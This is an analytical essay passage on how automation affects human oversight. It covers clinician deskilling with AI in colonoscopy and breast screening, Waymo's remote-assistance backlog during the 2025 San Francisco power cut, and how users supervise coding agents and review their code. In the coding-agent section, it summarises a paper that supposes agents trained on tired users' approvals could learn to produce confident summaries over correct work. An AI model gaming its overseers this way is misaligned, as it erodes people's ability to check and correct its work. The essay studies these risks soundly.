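Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may have been looking less carefully, rather than losing ability, because they had become used to the software marking polyps with a box. An earlier study found that endoscopists' eyes travelled less across the screen when the software was on. Three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to forget what an adenoma looks like, so a change in attention seems at least as likely as a loss of knowledge, and it might be easier to reverse.

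### A Norwegian trial that found no loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 mm.

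| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced (over 1,000 previous colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only significant change was that inexperienced doctors improved while they had the software. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the start.

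This is evidence against lasting deskilling, but it contradicts the Polish study less than it seems. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after the AI had been removed, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it for some patients. A habit of waiting for the software to draw a box could fade once the software is gone. The Norwegian trial also ignored polyps under 5 mm, so it could not have detected a decline in spotting them, and in the 685-patient trial much of the software's benefit came from growths that small. The experienced Norwegian doctors did no better with the software than without it. They may never have relied on it, which would leave little reason for their skill to change.

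The results are also consistent with a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the lower end of the confidence interval is a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Among the inexperienced doctors, two years of ordinary learning could have hidden some harm, and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after a hospital introduced the software. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas seemed to learn faster. Ordinary learning over time could have affected these results too. The present evidence makes a short-term drop plausible while doctors switch between aided and unaided work, but it does not prove a permanent loss.

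### Experiments with wrong AI advice

Doctors who have kept their skills may still fail to use them when the software is wrong. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six written cases and could choose to consult a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. One group received the model's ordinary suggestions. For the other group, the researchers inserted serious clinical errors into the suggestions for three of the cases, and that group's diagnostic reasoning was less accurate. The course did not fully protect these physicians from bad advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

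In an older experiment on mammograms, wrong suggestions greatly reduced radiologists' accuracy. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Software in clinical use is wrong far less often, and these readings had no consequences for patients, so the drop in a real clinic may be smaller.

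Software can also mislead readers by failing to flag a cancer. In a study of ten British breast-screening readers, the median reader caught 71% of a set of cancers when working alone, but 39% when using AI that had missed those same cancers. If software misses ten of every 100 cancers, these figures imply that readers using it would find about three fewer of those ten. The software would have to help them find at least three more of the other 90 for them to catch as many cancers overall as they would alone.

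MASAI was exposed to this risk because a cancer with a low score had only one reader, who could see the score before looking at the images. The researchers deliberately showed the scores because they expected low ones to reduce false alarms and high ones to make radiologists less likely to miss a cancer. Since cancers between screenings did not become more common, the gains seem to have at least offset any cancers missed because of a low score. The balance could be worse with weaker software or less experienced readers.

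In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice did about as much damage when physicians thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from a machine. A hospital could therefore reduce the problem by having people record their own opinion before they see anyone else's, whether from software or a colleague.

### Ways to keep skill in practice

The most direct remedy for loss of skill is regular work without AI. A hospital could keep MASAI's random assignment and have, say, one session in ten read without AI. In a programme that screens 100,000 women a year, two readers would then examine the mammograms of 10,000 women unaided. At MASAI's rates, that means about 9,200 extra readings a year and about 14 fewer cancers found at screening. The hospital would struggle to justify finding fewer cancers to the women concerned.

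In breast screening, a radiologist can read the mammogram unaided and commit to an opinion before seeing the software's score and marks. The radiologist gets practice on every case and the software can still catch what they miss, but any benefit of knowing the score in advance is lost. This is harder to arrange in colonoscopy, because the software works while the camera moves, and an unaided first look would mean examining the bowel twice.

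It is also unclear how much unaided work would help. The Polish endoscopists still performed an average of 34 unaided colonoscopies each over the three months, and their detection rate fell anyway. If inattention caused the decline, more unaided work might change little unless someone also told the doctors what they had missed.

Testing would at least show whether clinicians are losing skill. Sánchez proposes that hospitals audit how well clinicians work unaided and track how often they disagree with the software, but notes that nobody has yet validated either measure. Routine records accumulate too slowly to test individual doctors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, a hospital would need about 800 of a doctor's unaided colonoscopies from before AI was introduced and 800 from after. A doctor who performs 34 every three months would need about six years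 to complete the second 800.

A department can pool its doctors' results, as Budzyń and colleagues did. It can test individual doctors on stored images or videos with known answers, including cases that the software got wrong. These tests take staff time and put no patient at risk, but doctors may concentrate harder in a test than in routine work. To collect the cases that the software got wrong, the hospital would need staff to report its errors. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* recommends this kind of reporting, provided that it adds little to doctors' work.

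A hospital could also require trainees to become competent before they use AI. Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates levelled off after their first 300 colonoscopies, which suggests a possible threshold. But inexperienced doctors gain the most from the software. In the Norwegian trial, it raised the share of patients in whom they found a sizeable polyp by 7.6 percentage points, so over 300 colonoscopies without it, a trainee might miss such a polyp in about 23 more patients than with it. An attentive supervisor would catch some of these polyps.

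Pedersen and colleagues conclude the opposite from their results and would give trainees priority for AI. Their trial supports this for current patients, but it provides little evidence about doctors who start with AI on their first day, because every doctor in it had already done at least 100 colonoscopies. The inexperienced doctors' improvement also largely disappeared when they stopped using the software, so there is no sign that they learned to see better from using it. A reasonable compromise might be for the trainee to work unaided while the supervisor watches a second screen with the software on.

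### Whether a skill that machines perform better is worth keeping

All these measures take time or money, and some lead to missed diagnoses. If software is better at finding growths, a hospital could leave it on permanently and accept the loss of unaided skill. Colonoscopy figures give this some support. If AI raises the detection rate by 14 percentage points when it is on and lowers it by six when it is off, a department's overall rate rises as long as it uses AI in more than about 30% of procedures, and is highest if it always uses AI.

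However, the calculation depends on how much doctors gain from the software and on whether it is available. The experienced doctors in Norway gained nothing from it, so for doctors like them no benefit would offset a loss of skill. In MASAI, the system failed to score 0.7% of examinations, mostly because of software faults, and these went to two unaided radiologists. A regional programme could send such cases to a few people who keep practising without the software, but a small hospital whose system fails during a colonoscopy has to rely on the doctor performing it.

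The skill that fades is often the one that makes the software useful. In the MASAI trial, the rate of false alarms was low because radiologists reviewed what the software had flagged and rejected most of it. In colonoscopy, the software can mark only what the camera shows, so the doctor still has to clean the bowel, steer the camera and inspect thoroughly. Nobody has shown that doctors can lose the ability to spot small growths while keeping these other skills, though it may be possible.

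The case for delegation is stronger for some tasks. In a trial of 900 people, an autonomous system for detecting eye disease in people with diabetes caught 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without the disease, with no specialist reading the images. A clinic without an eye specialist loses no skill by using such a system. In a trial of written diagnostic cases, the language model GPT-4 scored 92% alone, while physicians scored 76% with its help and 74% without it. Much stronger models now exist, but the written cases supplied the relevant facts, and gathering those facts is a large part of diagnosis in a real clinic.

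A hospital that hands a skill over to a machine still has to check whether the machine works as well as the hospital believes. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked its performance across 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Even skilled doctors could not have worked this out from seeing the alerts one patient at a time. Hospitals need people with access to all the records and the statistical training to analyse them, whether or not their doctors keep up their own skills.

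## Driverless taxis: remote assistance during the San Francisco power cut

A fleet of driverless taxis can get into trouble all at once, because every car runs the same software and many may meet the same unusual condition in the same hour. This happened to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, when nearly a third of San Francisco lost power on 20 December 2025.

Waymo decides what its cars do alone and when they contact a person for help, under permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the state's Public Utilities Commission. According to Fortune, San Francisco's transport and fire officials flagged dozens of cases of stalled robotaxis in the months before the commission approved the commercial service in August 2023. So regulators knew about this kind of failure, even if they did not know how large it could become.

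### Answering a car's question and driving it remotely

A Waymo car steers, brakes and chooses its path by itself. When a situation is ambiguous, it can send a question to a remote assistance agent, and it may do so even when it could confidently proceed alone. The agent might check whether the car is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car can reject the suggestion. The exchange typically lasts seconds, and the agent then returns to a shared pool that serves other cars. Agents do not watch the cars between questions, so this is escalation rather than supervisory control.

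In remote driving, by contrast, a person operates the car from a distance. This requires one worker per car and is much more sensitive to connection delays. Tesla allows its staff to drive a robotaxi at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but the company told Senator Edward Markey in a February 2026 letter that nobody had used it outside training.

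Since most questions take seconds, a few people can serve many cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000, or one agent for every 43 cars, while the fleet was providing over 400,000 rides a week. Waymo does not disclose how often the cars ask for help. Its letter says only that the rate per mile has fallen and that the cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an agent replies. All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey asked refused to disclose the frequency, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Nobody outside Waymo can therefore work out how close its agents normally are to full capacity.

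Advice can still determine what a car does. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on wrong information from an agent. If a car waits for an agent's answer before moving, that answer works as permission, much like level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

### What happened on 20 December 2025

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the power cut, says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights on the day of the cut. But sometimes a car sent an agent a request to confirm that it was safe to go. In a filing to the utilities commission, Waymo (2026) gives the following sequence.

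- Around noon, traffic lights started to fail after a fire at an electricity substation. For the first few hours the cars had no notable trouble.
- Around 3 pm, Waymo began to call some cars back because its own facilities had lost power.
- Around 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level. Agents took longer to answer, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions.
- Around 5.55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back. It resumed the next day.

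Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, an average of nearly two per car, in which the car could not proceed without outside help by the commission's definition. In over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car by hand. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure must refer to stops. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

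SFCTA reports that stopped Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City officials also complained that Waymo in one case took almost an hour to respond to them. The mayor eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked him to clear the streets.

The cause was unclear at first. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) quotes experts who suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection to the agents. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* considers this possibility and two others. The cars might have rejected everything the agents suggested, or Waymo might have managed its queue of requests badly, making delays longer than a staff shortage alone would. Waymo itself attributes the problem to a backlog of requests.

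A rough calculation suggests that the number of agents may not fully explain the delays. If every one of the 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second answer, the work would have taken about 58 hours, or 50 minutes for 70 agents. The agents also had other cities to serve, the requests bunched together in the early evening, and cars may have asked more than once or about other obstacles. But Waymo certifies its agents for particular types of request, so perhaps only some of those on duty could answer requests about crossings. Outsiders cannot tell how much each factor mattered without knowing how many requests arrived and who was available to answer them. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo at first refused to give the commission even the number of stopped cars, citing trade secrets. Waymo released the count of stops three weeks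 later.

### Waymo's changes and the experts' criticisms

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when it had few cars, and that they worked well in smaller power cuts. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of requests they send. Staff also now get an alert when requests about dead traffic lights suddenly increase, so they can act sooner. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had also given its emergency hotline staff more training and set up a triage system for urgent problems.

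Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that this was apparently an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. In his view, Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once, and should have suspended the service as soon as they started having trouble. The timeline largely supports him, since the cars coped for five hours until the requests piled up. But Waymo had also chosen to make its cars wait for an answer, however long it took, and one of its main remedies changes how the cars behave. The failure seems to have come from combining that rule with a limited number of agents.

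Missy Cummings, whose work on dividing tasks between people and machines came up earlier, used to advise the US road safety regulator. She told Axios that the power cut was "not an edge case", because California loses power all the time. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, she argues that remote staff are there for the moments when the system does not respond as it should. She wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and require backup capacity for a catastrophic failure. She and Koopman would require companies to get further permits once their fleets pass a certain size.

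Waymo's experience supports the idea of a size threshold, because a rule that worked in small power cuts with a small fleet failed with hundreds of cars. Regulators could test how quickly a company clears a simulated surge in requests for help. Koopman has similarly suggested that companies hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. A fixed ratio of staff to cars would be cruder, because it would penalise a company whose cars rarely need help and might still be too low for a company whose cars all need it at the same time.

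### Why average demand is a poor guide

Suppose a company runs 1,000 cars and each sends its remote agents one question every ten hours. The agents receive 100 questions an hour and can answer 200, so they are busy half the time. If a power cut makes each car send one question an hour, the agents receive 1,000 an hour but can still answer only 200, so the backlog initially grows by 800 an hour. After a quarter of an hour, nearly 200 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait nearly an hour for an answer.

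The backlog eventually levels off because a waiting car sends no new questions. If B cars are waiting, the other 1,000 − B cars send 1,000 − B questions an hour. The agents can answer 200 an hour, so the backlog stops growing at B = 800. At that point, four fifths of the fleet is standing still, and each car waits about four hours for an answer.

Average demand barely reflects such a surge. If the surge lasts for one hour in every 1,000, the average rises from 100 questions an hour to 100.9, still only about half of capacity. A power cut causes trouble for hundreds of cars at once, but the company could overlook this if it assumed that its cars run into trouble independently of one another. It would then expect the hourly total to stay between about 80 and 120 nearly all the time, and a capacity of 200 would seem more than enough. Delays are also likely to do more harm than usual during a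 power cut, because ambulances and fire engines need the same streets.

### More staff, fewer requests, a safe fallback or withdrawal

Each of the main remedies requires someone, or the car itself, to have different expertise.

| Remedy | What it takes in the example | Where the expertise must be |
|---|---|---|
| More staff | Agents who can answer 1,000 questions an hour, five times as many as before | Remote agents |
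| Fewer requests | Each car asks no more than once every five hours | The car, and whoever tells it about the power cut |
| A safe action while waiting | The queue grows, but each car clears the junction after a minute or so | The car |
| Withdrawal of the fleet | No more than 200 cars stay on the road | Managers |

Doubling the staff in the example would still leave the backlog growing by 600 an hour at first, and a team large enough for the surge would be busy only a tenth of the time on an ordinary day. Reserve staff who normally do other jobs would be cheaper but would need regular practice. Waymo recertifies its agents every six months. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, brings in more people, moves work to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. Reducing the number of robotaxis limits the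 fleet to what the staff can support.

Waymo has mainly tried to reduce the number of requests. When someone marks a region as blacked out, that one decision can replace hundreds of nearly identical answers. This is efficient if those answers rarely stopped a car from doing something dangerous. Waymo has not published how often an agent told a car to stay put at a dark light, so outsiders cannot compare the harm those checks prevented with the delays they caused, which they would need to do to judge whether the checks were worthwhile. The remedy is also specific to power cuts. Even the new alert, as Waymo describes it, responds to requests about traffic lights, and the next surge may be about something else.

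A vehicle can take a safe action while it waits for help even if nobody predicted what would cause the delay. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, says that if no remote specialist answers one of Aurora's driverless trucks, it makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars can likewise pull over if they lose contact with the agents, but on 20 December the connection seems to have worked, and the cars kept waiting for answers that were slow to arrive.

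Smith, who works on the law of automated driving, thinks this affects how autonomous such a car really is. On the car industry's scale of driving automation, which is separate from Sheridan and Verplank's, a level 4 vehicle must reach a safe state without human help. He argues that level 3 might better describe a car that just pauses in a traffic lane, as no human driver would. He has spent four years pressing for a minimum standard for what counts as a safe state.

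But pulling over is hard in gridlock. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking one another, and software that treats each car as independent may not be able to determine which one has to move first. A time limit on waiting would therefore help most in the early minutes, before the streets fill up.

Withdrawing the fleet works for almost any problem, but managers have to recognise the problem early. Cars returning to a depot have to cross the same dark junctions, and Waymo's facilities had no power either, so it may be quicker to park the cars at the kerb. Withdrawal also leaves people without transport when they may need it most. During the power cut, San Francisco's rail systems also had to reduce service. Waymo withdrew its fleet again in November 2026. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that the company paused service at around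 11 am during heavy rain, after people had filmed its cars stopped on flooded streets.

### Crash data and new rules

The power cut doesn't show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers. In its letter to Markey, Waymo claims that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious or worse injuries than human drivers had in the same areas. This is the company's own comparison, but independent reporting points in a similar direction. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites the newspaper's analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles still tripled in 2025 because it had more cars on the road.

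Crash rates leave out most of the harm done on 20 December, because a delayed ambulance does not count as a crash. They also average over millions of ordinary miles, as the company in the invented example averaged over ordinary hours. A city could reasonably accept that robotaxis make its streets safer on most days and still want proof that the cars will not block those streets after an earthquake.

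California's new rules address part of this gap. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announces that companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds. When local officials close off an emergency area, a company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. The rules also set standards for the training and qualifications of remote staff, require companies to report immobilised vehicles, and let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size. Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026) gives 1 July 2026 as the start date for the emergency provisions.

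The DMV's announcement includes no minimum number of remote staff and no test of how a company handles a surge. An order for cars to leave an area may also achieve little if they are stuck behind one another. Senator Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance. He has asked the road safety regulator to investigate and says he is working on legislation.

### Later incidents and the risk of asking too little

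Many Waymo cars failed together again in July, when they ran out of charge while idling in holiday gridlock and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). More remote agents could not have recharged the cars, but managers could have withdrawn them earlier.

Other incidents suggest that the cars sometimes fail to request help when they need it. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June 2026 because the software had failed to recognise construction zones and closed ramps. Remote assistance offers little protection against such failures, because nothing prompts the car to request help.

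Waymo took corrective action, but in November three of its cars entered a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame. Another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways until it could show it had fixed the problem, and the company also suspended its freeway service in other states.

These failures make it riskier to reduce the number of requests. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, reports a further recall that month over closed freeway lanes and over junctions where a person directs traffic. Police had directed traffic at some San Francisco junctions during the power cut. If Waymo programs its cars to cross dark junctions more decisively, the cars also have to recognise when an officer is signalling them to stop.

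## Coding agents: from approving each step to reviewing results

Waymo decides for its whole fleet when a car should ask a person for help. The user of a coding agent, an AI agent that does software work, often makes that decision themselves and can change it from one task to the next. If a user asks the agent to make a login page load faster, it reads the relevant files, edits them, runs the program's tests and tries again if a test fails. The user has to decide which of these steps need their approval.

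### Three ways to give permission

Users and employers can delegate to a coding agent in roughly three ways.

- Approval of each action: the agent waits for the user's agreement before every edit or command, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. This is the default in Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic.
- Approval of a class of actions: the user might let the agent edit files in one folder and run tests freely, but make it ask before it deletes anything or connects to the internet. The agent then works at about level 7 for the permitted actions and level 5 for the rest.
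- Review at the end: the agent completes the task and a person examines the result. Software teams usually do this through a pull request, a package of proposed changes that colleagues can discuss, approve or reject before someone merges it into the main code.

Review at the end suits software because a change can stay out of the live product while people review it and tests run. But review comes too late if the agent has already deleted a database or sent private data to a stranger. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Most of these are presumably harmless. At that rate, if an agent takes 300 actions a day, a user who approves only the irreversible ones would get two or three requests a day instead of 300. This works only if the software can identify which actions are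 irreversible.

### Approvals and interruptions among Claude Code users

Anthropic's study is the largest public source on which settings people choose. It covers late 2025 and early 2026 and combines Claude Code sessions with a sample of 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. The company measured Claude Code's work in turns, which start when the agent begins working and end when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns lasted under 25 minutes in the autumn and over 45 minutes by January.

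Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving actions to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary, which is supervisory control.

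The additional interruptions could also have less encouraging explanations. A user who approves each action can redirect the agent by refusing, but one who has stopped approving each action has to interrupt instead. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. The people who reached 750 sessions within about five months of signing up were heavy users, who may have worked differently from the start.

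Many interruptions had little to do with catching errors. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to carry on alone. If these shares also hold for experienced users, those users interrupt to correct or inform the agent in about three turns out of 100. The study did not measure how many turns contain a serious mistake, so it is unclear whether that rate is high enough or far too low.

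The agent also escalates by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. The pattern suggests that Claude has some ability to recognise when it is unsure, though Anthropic warns that it may still stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Claude itself classified the study's data, including how complex each task was.

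Anthropic advises governments not to require approval of every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells the agent, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The newsletter Resilient Cyber highlights that users approve 93% of agents' permission requests. That rate alone doesn't show whether users are rubber-stamping, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 93% of requests if that share were reasonable. To distinguish careful users from careless ones, someone has to know which requests they should have refused.

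### The argument that supervising agents weakens the supervisor

Anthropic's interpretation assumes that experienced users can still tell when to step in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that using agents gradually destroys this ability. It extends Bainbridge's ironies of automation to agents in four steps.

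1. Agents ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve. This is known as approval fatigue.
2. An agent produces plans, reasoning, commands and code faster than anyone can read them, so users rely on shortcuts.
3. Because the agent does the work, users lose the skills they need to judge it, and newcomers may never acquire them.
4. Developers may train later agents on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour agents that produce confident summaries over agents that do correct work.

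This is a position paper, and the evidence it cites is much more direct for some steps than for others.

| Step | Evidence from people who use agents | Evidence by analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Approval fatigue | Mostly first-hand accounts and guidance from practitioners | Research on automation bias and complacency |
| Too much material | Studies of developers who supervise coding agents | Older research on mental workload |
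| Fading skill | No study that tracks agent users' skill over time | Colonoscopy, essay writing with a chatbot, automation experiments from 1995 |
| Worse training | None, and the paper presents the loop only as a possibility | Research on chatbots that flatter their users |

The second step has the best support. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Passi co-wrote both papers, so the study is not independent support for the argument, but it is at least evidence about coding agents.

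The third step matters most for the long term and relies most on analogy. The colonoscopy evidence is inconclusive, and finding a growth in a moving image is quite different from working out why a program fails.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, so its user has to follow a plan as it unfolds. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Anthropic's data suggest that users change how they supervise agents, but don't show that they catch more mistakes as a result.

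### Output and review at one software company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on the volume of work. It examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within twelve months. The company put no limit on their use of commercial coding tools. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

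| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a reviewer's written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests that AI reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer rose 2.09 times, but some of that increase might have happened without AI. To estimate AI's effect, He et al. compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same. For example, if a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 while those colleagues go from 20 to 24, the developer's output has risen by a factor of 1.5 and the colleagues' by 1.2. The estimated effect of AI is then a factor of 1.5 ÷ 1.2, or 1.25.

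The cautious estimate from this method is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use the company had reached by April 2026. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using the tools and kept rising as they used them more. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI, and estimates of the average effect of adoption range from 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method. Developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

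The number of pull requests at the company grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers by only 1.5. For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 afterwards. People reviewed about 89 of the 100 and about 211 of the 310, which is more than twice as many. But the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

The typical reviewer continued to comment on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may still have read those pull requests carefully. He and colleagues also compared pull requests by the same author in the same month. Those the company had labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first review to the merge. Reviewers at this company apparently did check AI-written code, but there was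 too much of it for them to review it all.

### Whether the quality of the code fell

The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo a faulty change, fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same part of the code than a new feature. He and colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

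That conclusion seems reasonable, but the measures could miss a slower decline. People can only revert faults they notice, and they were examining a smaller share of the code. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The records do not show whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, yet the share of pull requests left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%. Reviewers may have rejected more poor work, or developers may have abandoned more attempts because each one took less effort with AI. The first would be a sign that review was working, but the second would be little evidence either way.

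Conditions at this company were unusually favourable to AI, with generous budgets and many new projects. The gain was about 44% in codebases created since 2022, but only about 12% in older ones, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Companies with a lot of old code may gain less.

### Review at other organisations

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, across 224 organisations, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use. This gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests it depended more on who submitted the code than on whether AI had written it.

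The same paper found much less review of work by "fleet operators", its term for developers at the most automated end of the range. Their review rate dropped below 30%, but it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use. In projects that were active throughout, the rate fell less, to about 40%. Simply comparing fleet operators with other developers would therefore exaggerate the effect of agents.

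Studies of public pull requests give conflicting impressions of how closely people review AI's work. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of the five agents received more comments on average than people's did, although they were merged faster. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests made with AI were closed without any explicit review. Agents may get simpler tasks that need less scrutiny, so low review rates are not always a problem. Together, these studies support the claim that agents produce more than people can check, but they give much less support to the claim that people check each piece of AI's work less carefully.

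### Learning a programming library with AI

One randomised experiment now supports the claim about fading skill, although it tested a chat assistant rather than an agent. For the three-stage experiment in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who knew the programming language Python but had to learn Trio, a library (ready-made code) for running several tasks at once.

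1. Everyone completed a short warm-up exercise without AI.
2. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, as fast as they could. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full correct code on request.
3. Everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI. It tested whether they understood the main ideas, could read code and could find errors.

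The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group therefore scored 17 percentage points lower, or about a quarter fewer marks, though InfoQ (2026) and others describe the difference as 17%. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors, the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some participants spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions to the assistant.

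Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. InfoQ reports that participants who asked it about concepts scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. However, participants chose how to use it, and those who were keen to learn may have chosen differently from those who wanted to finish. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), the random assignment shows that access to AI lowered the average score, but the comparison between styles of use is only descriptive.

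The experiment measured whether people acquired a new skill, so it cannot show whether experienced developers lose skills they already have. It relates more to Bainbridge's concern about the next generation of operators. But more than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, so the problem does not seem confined to beginners. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it is unknown whether the gap would have lasted. Developers at work would also use the same library repeatedly and could learn it gradually. But an agent does more of the work than a chat assistant, which could widen the gap. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so even a small effect per task could add up.

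Studies of other skills suggest that AI can help or harm learning depending on who does the practice. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with about 1,000 high-school students in which an AI tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores by 17% on a later exam taken without AI. In another trial, 968 people practised empathic communication themselves while AI assessed and guided them, and their performance improved by nearly one standard deviation. A company could similarly try having junior developers write the code while the agent reviews it, though neither trial tested this for programming.

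### Remedies for tired or unpractised reviewers

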